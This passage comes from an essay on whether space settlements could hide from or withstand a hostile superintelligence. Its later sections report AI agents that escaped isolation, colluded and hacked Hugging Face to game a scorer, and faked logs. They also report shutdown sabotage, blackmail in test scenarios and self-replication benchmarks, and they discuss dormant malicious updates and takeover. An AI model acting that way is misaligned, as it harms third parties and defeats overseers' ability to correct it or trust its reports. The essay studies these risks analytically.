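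Astronomers already search for objects of about this size and temperature when they look for near-Earth asteroids. NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to find most near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 metres. The habitat in the earlier calculations, with a radius of 5 km, would look like an asteroid 10 km across, and astronomers have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids that large.

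The table gives rough distances at which two existing telescopes could detect a room-temperature settlement, as multiples of Earth's distance from the Sun. Neptune is about 30 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. WISE mapped the whole sky in 2010. The James Webb Space Telescope is far more sensitive, but its figures assume a three-hour exposure of the right spot.

| Heat given off | People, at 10 kilowatts each | WISE | Webb |
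|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megawatt | 100 | 0.1 | 3 |
| 100 megawatts | 10,000 | 1 | 28 |
| 110 gigawatts | 11 million | 33 | 930 |

Astronomers today would be unlikely to find a small settlement beyond Mars, because the James Webb Space Telescope's infrared camera sees only a tiny patch of sky at once. At three hours per patch, it would need about 20,000 years to cover the whole sky. But a superintelligence could build 20,000 such telescopes and finish in a year.

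It could also build bigger telescopes. A source twice as far away looks four times fainter, and a mirror twice as wide collects four times as much light, so the mirror's width has to grow in proportion to the distance. A mirror about 15 km wide, and otherwise as good as Webb, could detect the 100-megawatt settlement from a light-year away, and one 150 km wide could detect it from ten light-years. If the mirrors weighed a kilogram per square metre, 20,000 of the larger size would use about as much material as an asteroid 6 km across contains, which is very little for an agent that can take Mercury apart.

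### Cold surfaces, burial and records

Settlers could make their heat harder to notice by radiating it from a larger, colder surface. To radiate 100 megawatts at 50 degrees above absolute zero, they would need a sphere more than 9 km across, which would glow mainly at wavelengths too long for Webb to see. The total heat would be the same, so the agent could still find it with telescopes built for those wavelengths. This method also works only from about Neptune's orbit outwards, because closer in, sunlight alone keeps a dark surface warmer than 50 degrees above absolute zero.

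Burial in a large, cold moon would work better, at least for a while. Heat takes around 30,000 years to travel through a kilometre of rock, so the settlers could pump their waste heat into the ground around them. In a thousand years, 100 megawatts would warm a block of rock and ice 2.5 km on each side by about 100 °C. The settlers would have to avoid warm vents, radio signals and new mines on the surface. They would also depend on the agent not wanting the moon for its materials.

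A comet has much less room to store heat. If a comet 10 km across contained the same settlement, its surface would eventually settle at about 49 degrees above absolute zero. An ordinary comet 10,000 times as far from the Sun as Earth would be about 10 degrees or less, so the inhabited one would stand out.

None of this helps if the agent knows where the settlers went. An international convention in force since 1976 requires states to register the objects they launch and their basic orbits. Builders, suppliers and relatives would have records too, and an agent that had taken over Earth could probably read most of them. If those records narrowed the search to one square degree of sky, about five times the area of the full Moon, one telescope like Webb could cover it in six months.

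Settlers might change course after leaving, but their engines would be visible. Suppose the two-million-tonne ship from the previous section brakes from a tenth of the speed of light over one year. It would have to shed energy about 300 million times as fast as the 100-megawatt settlement does. If a similar share of that energy came out as infrared light, Webb could see the ship from about seven light-years away, which is further than Proxima Centauri.

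### Whether a search would be worthwhile

In *Beware general visible prey* (2015), the economist Robin Hanson argues that hiding places may run out as technology improves. Predators in nature seldom eat all their prey, because the last animals are harder to find, but starving people with easy access to a granary will empty it. Hanson fears that the solar system will become more like the granary. Moving into space puts more distance between people, but this is a one-time gain, while surveillance and travel keep improving.

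Suppose there are a thousand hidden settlements. If searchers find and destroy a tenth of those remaining each year, about 350 are left after ten years, and the average number left falls below one after 66 years. If the searchers have a complete map and destroy a hundred each year, none are left after ten years.

About a hundred billion comets circle the Sun, which Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, calls "a small enough number" for predators to map and track. He was writing about future people and their robot descendants plundering one another, but the point applies to a superintelligence as well. It could also send a probe to every comet. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for probes that slow to a stop from half the speed of light, this would use about seven minutes of their solar swarm's output. Hanson still favours hidden refuges, and thinks survival would depend on how small a viable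 group can be and how many well-protected places it can find.

In a comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Aviel Parrack described a more hopeful view he used to hold. He had thought a civilisation could hide by spreading across many secret sites in interstellar space, because even a swarm of machines bent on expansion would not search for millennia to find them. He came to think this safety was not enough, because it would protect cruel civilisations as well as good ones.

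His argument works well if the agent wants only resources, because a site with a few thousand tonnes of equipment and no star nearby is hardly worth a trip. It is less convincing if the agent fears a rival, since 20,000 large mirrors would be a tiny use of resources compared with the benefit of removing even a one-in-a-trillion danger to its future.

Survivors would be much easier to hide if they were dormant. A store of frozen embryos or digital minds that ran on one kilowatt would give off 100,000 times less heat than the 10,000 settlers, and the 150 km mirror would have to be about 300 times closer to detect it. But somebody or something would have to revive them later, and a growing population would need more power.

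### Dodging a beam

An agent that finds a settlement could launch a projectile at it. A thousand-tonne projectile moving at 1% of the speed of light carries as much energy as a billion tonnes of TNT, around 20 times the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. Ships and free-floating habitats could dodge a projectile that couldn't steer.

Lukas Finnveden argued in a June 2025 comment on the same essay that a moving target might avoid a laser beam, even though nobody can see the beam coming. To destroy something far away, an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a very small area, so defenders can move unpredictably to keep the attacker from knowing where to aim. Finnveden said that this was only one argument, but he put the chance that attackers have the advantage below 50%.

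Consider a target one light-hour away, a little over a billion kilometres. The attacker sees the target where it was an hour ago, and the beam takes another hour to arrive, so the target has two hours to move. If it accelerates at 0.001 metres per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of Earth's gravity, it moves

½ × 0.001 × 7,200² ≈ 26,000 metres

or 26 km.

The beam also spreads as it travels, at an angle of about 1.22 × λ/D for a wavelength λ and a mirror of width D. With a wavelength of one micrometre and a 10-metre mirror, its radius after one light-hour is about 130 km. A target that had moved 26 km would still be inside the beam, but a 100-gigawatt laser would deliver less than 2 watts per square metre, compared with about 1,360 from sunlight at Earth. A mirror 1 km wide would narrow the beam to a radius of 1.3 km and deliver about 18,000 watts per square metre. That could heat a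 dark sphere to around 260 °C if the beam stayed on it, but a target that had moved 26 km would be well outside the beam.

The dodging uses a lot of fuel. Accelerating at that rate all year adds up to a change in speed of more than 31 km per second. With an exhaust speed of 30 km per second, typical of today's ion engines, the settlement would use about 65% of its mass in the first year. Dodging would take less fuel further out, where the attacker's information is older. At ten light-hours, well beyond Neptune, a habitat of 5 km radius could avoid the beam from the 1 km mirror using less than 1% of its mass a year.

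A powerful attacker could aim at every place the target might have reached. At one light-hour, about 390 of the narrow beams would cover the circle of possible positions. They would need 39,000 gigawatts, which is more than humanity uses today but only a ten-trillionth of the Sun's output. At one light-year, a ship that changed its speed by 1 km per second could be anywhere in a circle 126 million km across. Covering that circle at the same intensity would take more than half the Sun's output. Against an attacker with a large solar swarm, dodging is therefore a good defence between the stars but a poor one inside the solar system.

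A settlement on a planet or moon can't dodge, because an attacker can calculate its position years ahead. Settlers could shelter from a beam under tens of metres of rock, but the attacker could then crash objects into the site or send machines to dig them out.

### Weapons that steer or copy themselves

A guided weapon gets around the delay by carrying its own sensors, which give it more recent information about the target as it approaches. If the target moves 26 km, the weapon can follow. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, expects such weapons to be able to home in on a single habitat from another galaxy.

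Wiblin hopes that defenders would only need to push the weapon off course. A laser could vaporise part of its surface, which would blind its sensors and nudge it sideways, using far less energy than the attacker needed to launch it. Defenders could also scatter dust along the likely approaches, since hitting dust would badly damage a fast weapon.

Defenders need early warning for this. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of the physics behind such claims, gives the defender's laser about 4,000 seconds to act on a weapon that crosses the last light-hour at 90% of the speed of light. But light from the weapon at that distance takes 3,600 seconds to reach the target, so a settlement without outposts further out would have only about 400 seconds to respond before impact.

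Machines sent to capture settlers or take over their equipment have to stop when they arrive, so they need fuel for braking. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) treats this as the basic weakness of invading ships. Wiblin adds that their exhaust would reveal them for as long as they were braking. Fugitives who want to settle somewhere have the same problem because they also have to brake.

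Self-replicating probes might avoid a fight on arrival by landing somewhere quiet and building up their numbers. Jordan Stone, who wrote the 2025 essay on interstellar travel, estimated a 75% chance that self-replicating machines, if released, would end a galactic civilisation. He could not conceive of a defence against a probe that observes the defences and redesigns itself to beat them. Finnveden doubted that such machines would end an advanced civilisation, which could probably find and destroy the machines' weapons in time. A commenter on Overcoming Bias said that replicating machines give off heat, and that defenders can usually rebuild faster than the attackers receive reinforcements.

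The defenders' chance of finding the probes in time depends on how well they can watch their surroundings. Suppose the first machine uses 10 kilowatts and the number of machines doubles every year. After about 13 years, the machines together use 100 megawatts, as much as the settlement of 10,000 people. A civilisation with thousands of telescopes could probably spot them long before then, but a struggling colony might not, particularly if the machines were building on the far side of another moon.

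### The dispute over offence and defence

Stone argued in June 2025 that conflict between star systems would favour attackers, though he noted that most people he had discussed it with disagreed. He pointed out that nuclear weapons could destroy any country within an hour, even one built over thousands of years. He assumed that at the limits of technology some weapon would overcome every defence. His best example was vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the basic state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody knows whether it is possible, and it would kill the attacker too, so it would suit only an agent that didn't care about its own survival. Stone now leans towards the view that basic physics favours defenders, though he thinks the size of their advantage is hard to estimate.

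*Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, makes the most detailed case that defenders would have the advantage, though Millidge cautions that he is not a physicist. In Wiblin's account of the argument, two civilisations each control a whole galaxy and have invented everything useful. The defender lives in billions of small habitats that move at random. An attacker in the next galaxy must aim its lasers using information millions of years old, the defender has long warning of guided weapons, and invading ships are fragile and far from home. Even an agent that wanted only paperclips would make more of them by using its own galaxy than by invading another.

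These conclusions change at shorter distances. The political scientist Daniel Deudney compares the future solar system to the Polynesian islands with hydrogen bombs. He thinks giant lasers could strike across the inner solar system about as quickly as ballistic missiles cross the Earth. The travel times support this, since light from Earth always reaches Mars in less than the roughly half hour a long-range missile takes to reach its target. Deudney accepts that the outer solar system is too large for anything like an instant strike. Settlers there would have more time to prepare, but only if they could detect the weapon before it arrived.

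Wiblin's view of the near future is similar to Deudney's. He says the defender's advantage depends on being mature, dispersed and well prepared, and that people on Earth and Mars would be highly vulnerable. He thinks humanity could almost certainly have backups in random orbits around the Sun within a thousand years. Even military writers concerned with today's satellites disagree about who has the advantage. The Space Review has published an argument, based on the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, that defence is the stronger form of war in space. Others think whoever strikes first has the advantage.

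### When one side is far stronger

Even where conditions favour defence, an attacker can win by using more power. Suppose the 10,000 settlers put all of their 100 megawatts into defence, and each watt they use forces the attacker to use a million. The attacker then needs 100,000 gigawatts, which is about one part in 40 billion of the power available to an agent that collected 1% of the Sun's output. The defender's advantage would have to be billions of times larger before the attack took a noticeable share of the agent's power.

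An attacker's greater intelligence could also reduce the defender's advantage. Millidge considers two civilisations that know the same physics and have the same weapons, so neither can surprise the other with an invention. Human settlers facing a superintelligence could prepare only for attacks they had thought of.

Defence might still matter if a superintelligence had only just taken over Earth. It might have a few rockets and no solar swarm, so a well-defended settlement could hold out until the superintelligence's industry grew. If its goals were limited, having to spend even modest resources might deter it. Defence might also matter at another star, because the first probes to arrive could be tiny, like the 30-gram payloads in Armstrong and Sandberg's design. Settlers who got there first would have much more industry than the probes, but would need to find the probes before they multiplied.

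A friendly superintelligence could design the defences and react quickly enough to use them, but it would also need resources. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* proposes that, if extra resources can give one side a decisive advantage, the defensive AI must control at least enough of them to beat any weapon that someone could build from the rest if it is to succeed. A friendly AI that stayed on Earth might not control enough, because a hostile AI that escaped into space could build a laser with a beam wider than Earth or steer a large enough asteroid towards the planet.

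A commenter replied that defenders on Earth might easily wreck such a laser, because large structures in space are fragile and a small projectile could make one collapse. The original poster agreed but pointed out that the hostile AI could build it farther away. Defenders therefore seem to have a real chance early on, if they notice the weapon and strike before it is finished.

The proposed minimum would be very hard for a settlement on Mars to meet. The hostile superintelligence would start with Earth and could expand to Mercury and the asteroids and use the Sun's energy. A friendly superintelligence on Mars would have to stop this expansion or match it, and its growing industry would make the settlement impossible to hide. By the reasoning in the earlier section on threats, trying to build the friendly superintelligence could also provoke an attack.

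Settlers would not need a friendly superintelligence just to hide, although one could help them hide well. They would almost certainly need one to win a long war against a mature hostile superintelligence. People on Earth would already have failed to make a superintelligence that shared their goals, and the settlers would have to succeed with fewer researchers and probably less time. If they had solved the problem before Earth fell, they would have done better to use the solution there.

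## Attack by signal, and what current AI systems have done

A hostile superintelligence might defeat a settlement without sending any machines there. It could transmit software that takes over the settlement's computers, or messages that persuade the settlers to do what it wants. The settlement might also depend on an AI that turns against it. These dangers lower I, the earlier formula's factor for surviving hostile signals and any AI already on site.

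### What light delay prevents

An intruder who breaks into a computer elsewhere on Earth can see the result of each attempt in a fraction of a second and adjust the next one. If the computer were on Mars, an intruder on Earth would wait 6 to 44 minutes for each result. A break-in that needs 100 exchanges would take ten seconds on Earth, at a tenth of a second each, but between ten hours and three days on Mars, and about 850 years at Proxima Centauri. Settlers might well notice an intrusion that went on for days, so Musk's claim that light delay would give people time to stop an attack is right about attacks that need repeated exchanges.

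The signal delay doesn't protect against a program that carries its own instructions, because the program crosses space once and then runs as fast as the computers it has reached. A superintelligence could prepare a program for many different situations, or send an AI that works out each step for itself.

How much an attacker can send depends on the settlement's radio or laser link. The table compares a very slow link with a fast one, ignoring errors and interruptions.

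| What the attacker sends | At 2,000 bits per second | At 25 million bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| A letter of 2,000 characters | 8 seconds | under a thousandth of a second |
| A 10-megabyte program | 11 hours | 3 seconds |
| A one-terabyte AI model | 127 years | 4 days |

Settlers who kept only the slow link could therefore block a large AI model, but not a small program or a letter. A small program might be enough for an attack if it could change the instructions of an AI the settlers already had.

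A written message might also be enough. It could contain false news, an offer of rescue, or the design for a better water recycler with a hidden flaw, in which case the settlers would build the weapon themselves. Light delay slows conversation but doesn't make a single message less persuasive.

### Settlements that stop listening

Ord holds that AI risk is almost completely correlated between planets. Rendall replied in 2024 that an AI can spread by signal only if there is somebody to receive it. He expected some groups to leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, and others to leave in order to preserve humanity. He thought many of them would cut off contact, partly because they feared this kind of attack. If there were enough settlements, only a minority would have to succeed.

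Rendall is right that a radio signal cannot take over a computer that has no way to receive it. But he conceded that some people would break a ban on listening. Even the totalitarian states of the twentieth century could not stop everyone from listening to foreign radio, and a superintelligence might be very good at tricking people into tuning in. If each of 10,000 settlers had a one in 100,000 chance per year of secretly listening, the chance that at least one of them had done so within 50 years would be above 99%. One listener would not necessarily doom the settlement, since that person might not believe the message or have access to anything important. The settlers would do better to protect their critical machines from a persuaded insider than to rely on nobody ever listening.

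Rendall suggested that some settlements would use their own superintelligences to enforce the ban. This would expose them to the danger that isolation is meant to prevent, unless they had solved the problem that Earth failed to solve. He also imagined settlements that gave up modern technology, or lost it in a catastrophe, and survived in Neolithic conditions. This would be possible only where people could breathe without machines.

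Settlers could also close their link to Earth too late. A superintelligence planning to take over Earth could first send them a harmful program, disguised as a routine update, that stays inactive until later. Settlers who waited for bad news before closing the link would already have the program. To be safe, they would have to close the link in advance, but they couldn't do that while they still needed supplies, because pumps and medical machines from Earth would arrive with software installed.

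Settlers could restrict the link to Earth without cutting it, by accepting only text for people to read or by holding every update for a year before installing it. The delay would help if somebody on Earth found a fault in the update during that year and reported it. But once a hostile superintelligence controlled Earth, nobody there could give an honest warning, and settlers who did not know that Earth had fallen might take the lack of complaints as a sign that the update was safe.

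### What isolation would cost

A settlement with no outside connections would need fewer security updates, because attackers would have fewer ways in. It would still have to fix ordinary faults and write programs for new equipment. A few thousand people would have trouble maintaining all the software that millions of people on Earth now share.

Isolated settlers would also lose help with navigation, since spacecraft on long flights rely heavily on tracking stations on Earth to work out where they are. Settlers could build their own stations and beacons, but any ship bringing people or parts would have to communicate with them. They would also need their own doctors and solar storm warnings. A large settlement could handle most of these problems more easily than a small one.

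The need for AI is harder to avoid. Wang argues in *Space AI* (2025), a survey of the field, that communication delays and urgent decisions make purely manual control inadequate for many future missions. NASA's Mars rovers already use on-board software to spot hazards and choose a path, because a driver on Earth would see each obstacle too late. Wang also lists life support, habitat construction and the search for local materials as jobs for AI in future settlements.

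Light delay therefore has opposite effects on I. It makes remote control from Earth harder, but it also gives settlers a reason to let local software make decisions without waiting for people on Earth. The more capable that software is, the more an attacker gains by corrupting it. More capable software could also do more harm if its own goals conflicted with the settlers', and isolation would not protect them from it because they would have brought it with them.

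The settlers could limit what such an AI controls. Suppose each person has 100 cubic metres of air and the machines that clean it stop working. Carbon dioxide would take about nine days to reach 5% of the air, a dangerous level, so people would have time to switch to manual controls. They would not have that time if the software opened the airlocks. A settlement could let AI run the air cleaners but design each airlock so that only a person turning a wheel could open both doors. This arrangement would need more workers and probably be less efficient, which a struggling colony might find hard to accept.

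### AI and data centres in space in 2026

The AI now in space mostly steers rovers, processes data and helps satellites avoid collisions, but companies want to put far more computing power there. In January 2026, SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellite radio links in the United States, to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (FCC, 2026) describes satellites that would orbit 500 to 2,000 km above Earth and communicate mainly by laser, with one another and with SpaceX's existing Starlink satellites. SpaceX called the system a first step towards a civilisation that can use the Sun's full power. The application also mentions "ensuring humanity's multi-planetary future amongst the stars" (Forrester, 2026, *SpaceX wants 1m extra satellites*).

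The FCC approved SpaceX's plan on November 25, 2026, over objections from Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). TechRadar's *This will be a great asset to America and the world* reports that the approval covers only backup radio links, for satellites between 500 and 1,002 km up. SpaceX asked for an exemption from the usual deployment deadlines, but it must have one satellite working by November 2033, a tenth of them by 2035 and all of them by November 2040. About 17,000 satellites are in operation today, and the full system of 1 million would multiply that number by nearly 60.

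SpaceX expects the first of these satellites as early as 2028, according to its stock-market filing, as reported in CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*. But in the same filing, it warns investors that orbital AI computing and industry on the Moon and beyond rely on "unproven technologies, and may not achieve commercial viability". According to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026), securities law requires such warnings, which also protect a company from lawsuits, so they are weak evidence that SpaceX expects to fail.

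Google is starting smaller, with two prototype satellites that it plans to launch by early 2027 with Planet, a satellite company, to test its AI chips in orbit. Google Research's *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* favours orbit because a solar panel in the right orbit can produce up to eight times as much power as on Earth, almost continuously. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, has asked the FCC to approve its own orbital data centres and was still waiting in November, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026).

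None of these data centres would be far enough away to provide protection. Light crosses 2,000 km in less than a hundredth of a second, so an AI that had taken over Earth's networks could control them without noticeable delay. It would also gain the factories that build the data centres and the rockets that launch them. That would shorten the early period in which a settlement's defences might hold.

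### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

No experiment has tested whether an AI would pursue people who had fled far away. But there is evidence about what current AI agents do when isolation or someone else's property keeps them from a goal. The largest case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

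OpenAI let three outside researchers study the incident at its offices for six days, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the failure of isolation to a shared service that supplied the agents with software. The service did not keep its users apart, so an agent with permission to install software could also leave messages there for others. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined in. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. A settlement that closed every link except the one for updates would rely on a similar channel.

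The agents were apparently trying to pass their tests. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be broken into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and only secondarily, if at all, to steal answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were trying to evade.

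The agents attacked Hugging Face for an instrumental reason. They had nothing against it and wanted only information they thought it held. They also recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, yet over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board soon joined in. They were also mistaken about the scorer. An agent might make a similar mistake about settlers, attacking a harmless settlement because it wrongly believed they were building a rival.

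The incident gives less support to the idea that AI would pursue a target indefinitely. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply once many of the agents' runs had ended and the break-in had revealed little about the scorer. One agent planned a risky experiment on the scorer just before submitting its work. It estimated that the experiment had perhaps more than a 20% chance of spoiling its task and less than a 5% chance of helping, and it dropped the plan. This resembles the earlier rule that an attack must prevent more loss to the attacker than it causes, although the agent was weighing a test result and not its whole future.

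Other agents did take risks for the group. Some left scripts that would report on the scorer after their own runs had ended, too late to help themselves. Recruiter agents looked for others that were running out of time and pressed them to try dangerous experiments. A hostile superintelligence might similarly recruit a settlement's AI through ordinary messages, without breaking into it. However, one researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they were willing to help. An AI without that training might ignore such requests.

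The agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked entries, all of them small tests, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer. An AI could deceive settlers in the same way if they relied on its own log to check whether it was running the air supply properly, so they would need separate gauges.

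The test conditions shaped the behaviour. OpenAI had switched off safeguards against hacking, the exercises rewarded hacking, and many tasks had no honest solution. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent and did not intend to release. The investigators had to rely on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the records, even though copies of it had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have. The inquiry did not examine whether the agents would have caused more serious harm in other circumstances.

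Cotra went further in her newsletter, writing that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). This is her personal judgement about how quickly the danger is growing. In the days the investigators studied, hundreds of cooperating agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, which is a much easier task than taking over a planet.

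### Self-replication and resistance to shutdown

A program that reached a settlement would have to keep itself running there, and probably copy itself, without help from its sender. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, which tests the skills an AI would need to spread by itself. These include obtaining money and computing power, copying out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI), running the copies on new machines and keeping them running. The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each task. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so in 9 groups.

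The institute concluded that these models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. They could rent computers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. Those models are now well out of date. The institute reported in December 2025 that success on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, though it still thought AI was unlikely to succeed at self-replication in real conditions.

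A program on Mars might not have to pass an identity check or rent anything, but it would have few computers to hide in. Settlers could list every machine able to run a large model and measure how much power each one used. Nobody could search every data centre on Earth for an unwanted copy.

Other experiments test whether models resist being switched off. Palisade Research, an American non-profit, gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. In July 2025 results, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100. Palisade's later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, covered more models and reported sabotage rates as high as 97% in some conditions.

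Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models resisted because it was unclear whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When the researchers told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested, including o3. Palisade replied that some models still resisted when it gave them clearer instructions of its own. For most models, the results seem to reflect a strong drive to finish a task more than a drive to survive. That would not necessarily make people in the way any safer, since the agents in July were also trying to finish a task.

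In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested how AI models react to being replaced. It gave each model control of a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. In a more extreme version, most of the models cancelled an emergency call and left the executive to die. Anthropic stressed that it had designed the scenarios to leave few other options, and that it knew of no such behaviour in real use. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where its output described the situation as real, but in 6.5% of those where its output described the situation as a test.

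All of these models are far weaker than a superintelligence, and the people in their way were nearby and about to interfere. Settlers who had left Earth and cut off contact would pose a much smaller and more distant threat. A more relevant experiment would give an agent a long task in a simulated solar system where a group of people had moved away and stopped communicating. Researchers could vary how likely the group was to return, and see whether the agent used any resources to find them and whether it stopped looking once the task was finished.

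## What the silence of the sky can show

Nobody can test whether a hostile superintelligence would pursue survivors into space, but other civilisations may have done so by accident. If superintelligences often arose, spread between the stars and destroyed everyone they met, we should expect either to see what they built or not to exist. Astronomers have looked for radio signals, laser pulses and the waste heat of giant structures, but have found none.

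*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) traces the paradox to a question the physicist Enrico Fermi asked at Los Alamos in 1950, "Where are they?" It points out that if civilisations are common, any habit or disaster that explains the silence must apply to almost all of them. If 99% destroyed themselves, the other 1% could still leave signs across the sky.

### Probes that home in on radio

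The scientist and novelist David Brin reviewed explanations for the sky's silence in *The Great Silence* (1983). He noted that if ships can cross between stars even at modest speeds, space-faring species or their machines should be all over the galaxy. One of his explanations for their absence is "deadly probes". In a popular essay, *Xenology*, he describes two ways they might arise. A civilisation might release self-replicating killer probes by accident, or a paranoid species might build them to prevent competition. The second kind would wait for new radio traffic and then attack its source with bombs.

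According to *The 'Great Silence'*, a lecturer's summary of the review, Brin thought this explanation fit all the facts. It doesn't require life to be rare or aliens to dislike travel, and one paranoid species in 10,000 might be enough.

Earth's survival so far is a weak test of the idea. People have been broadcasting for about a century. A probe d light-years away would detect the first broadcasts after d years and, at a tenth of the speed of light, take another 10d years to get here, so any probe within about nine light-years should have arrived by now. Our survival is evidence against a galaxy with a hostile probe at every star, but not against one where the probes are farther apart.

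It would also be odd for such probes to wait for radio signals before attacking. Earth had only microbes for some two billion years, and a machine built to prevent rivals could have sterilised it at any point. But if probes did sterilise most living planets early, nobody would have evolved on those planets to notice.

### The dark forest

The dark forest hypothesis holds that civilisations keep silent because others may destroy any that reveal themselves. The name comes from a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin, which compares civilisations to armed hunters creeping through a wood. *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2023) sets out the hypothesis's two premises, that no civilisation can be sure of another's intentions and that a weak civilisation might suddenly overtake a strong one in technology.

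Naudé, an economist, models this as a game. Earth chooses whether to broadcast. If it does, a civilisation at Proxima Centauri hears the signal and can reply, stay silent or strike. A strike destroys Earth and gives the aliens a gain g, the value of preventing a future attack. Every other outcome is worth zero to both sides. If g is above zero, the aliens would strike, and Earth foresees this and stays silent.

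The result depends on Naudé's assumption that the aliens gain nothing from a friendly reply, use up nothing in a strike and run no risk by attacking. If a strike used resources worth c and had a chance r of provoking someone else into inflicting a loss M, the aliens would strike only if g were greater than c + r × M. Naudé mentions that a strike might give away the attacker's position, but he doesn't include this risk in his game.

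*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) examines sixteen treatments of the decision whether to strike another civilisation and finds that ten assume that all the players are known. A real civilisation can never know that it has found all its neighbours, and an unseen one might punish a strike or reward restraint.

In Dam's main example, a civilisation knows that its neighbour will attack at every later step. Over two later steps, it can expect to last 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. But striking is certain to be the better choice, whatever else the civilisation believes, only if it puts the chance of an unseen party acting at 44.5% or less. Over two hundred steps, that limit falls to 3.9%, because unseen parties have longer to intervene. Dam also shows that a strike can sometimes protect the striker by drawing in a weak attacker that puts off a strong one, so these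 limits aren't an argument for peace.

*Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) suggests another motive for hiding or striking. In its example, less than an hour passes aboard a ship travelling close to the speed of light for each year in the rest of the galaxy. A harmless neighbour could therefore make more than 160 years of technical progress while one week passes on the ship.

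Silence would also be a poor way to hide. NASA's planned telescope, the Habitable Worlds Observatory, would look for oxygen and methane in the air of distant planets. Aliens with a similar telescope could have detected life on Earth long before anyone here built a radio. The hypothesis holds only if nearly every civilisation hides, because a single one that expanded openly and survived would end the silence.

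Naudé applies the hypothesis to AI. He expects any advanced aliens we meet to be artificial, and suggests that they might attack by broadcasting harmful code or the plans for a disguised bomb. He concludes that humanity should speed up its own AI development so it can defend itself. That would increase the danger from AI on Earth to guard against hostile aliens, for which the only evidence is that nobody has seen any aliens. He concedes that the argument may project human habits onto machines, which might instead cooperate with or avoid one another.

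If the dark forest hypothesis is right, a hostile superintelligence might want to silence human survivors before their radio signals attracted the attention of other civilizations. But the engines and weapons it used to chase them could attract more attention than the signals.

### Civilisations too fast to see coming

Hanson, the economist who fears that hiding places will run out, has also worked on a model in which aliens already occupy much of the universe. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson, Martin and colleagues call aliens "loud" if they expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the regions they control.

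Hanson and colleagues start from the observation that humans seem to have appeared early. If life must pass n very unlikely steps to produce a civilisation, the chance that it has done so by time t grows as tⁿ. With six steps, their middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce one. About 95% of stars outlive the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand, so most civilisations should arise far in the future. Hanson and colleagues explain our early date by proposing that loud civilisations will soon fill the universe, so any civilisation that sees an empty sky must arise before that happens.

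They estimate that loud civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. If these civilisations expand fast enough, we could see no sign of them. Suppose an expansion starts D light-years away and moves at a fraction s of the speed of light. Its light reaches us after D years and its frontier after D/s years, so we could watch it coming for D × (1/s − 1) years. For a starting point a billion light-years away, ignoring cosmic expansion, this gives the following warning times.

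| Speed of expansion, as a fraction of light speed | Time between first sight and arrival |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 billion years |
| 0.5 | 1 billion years |
| 0.9 | 110 million years |
| 0.99 | 10 million years |

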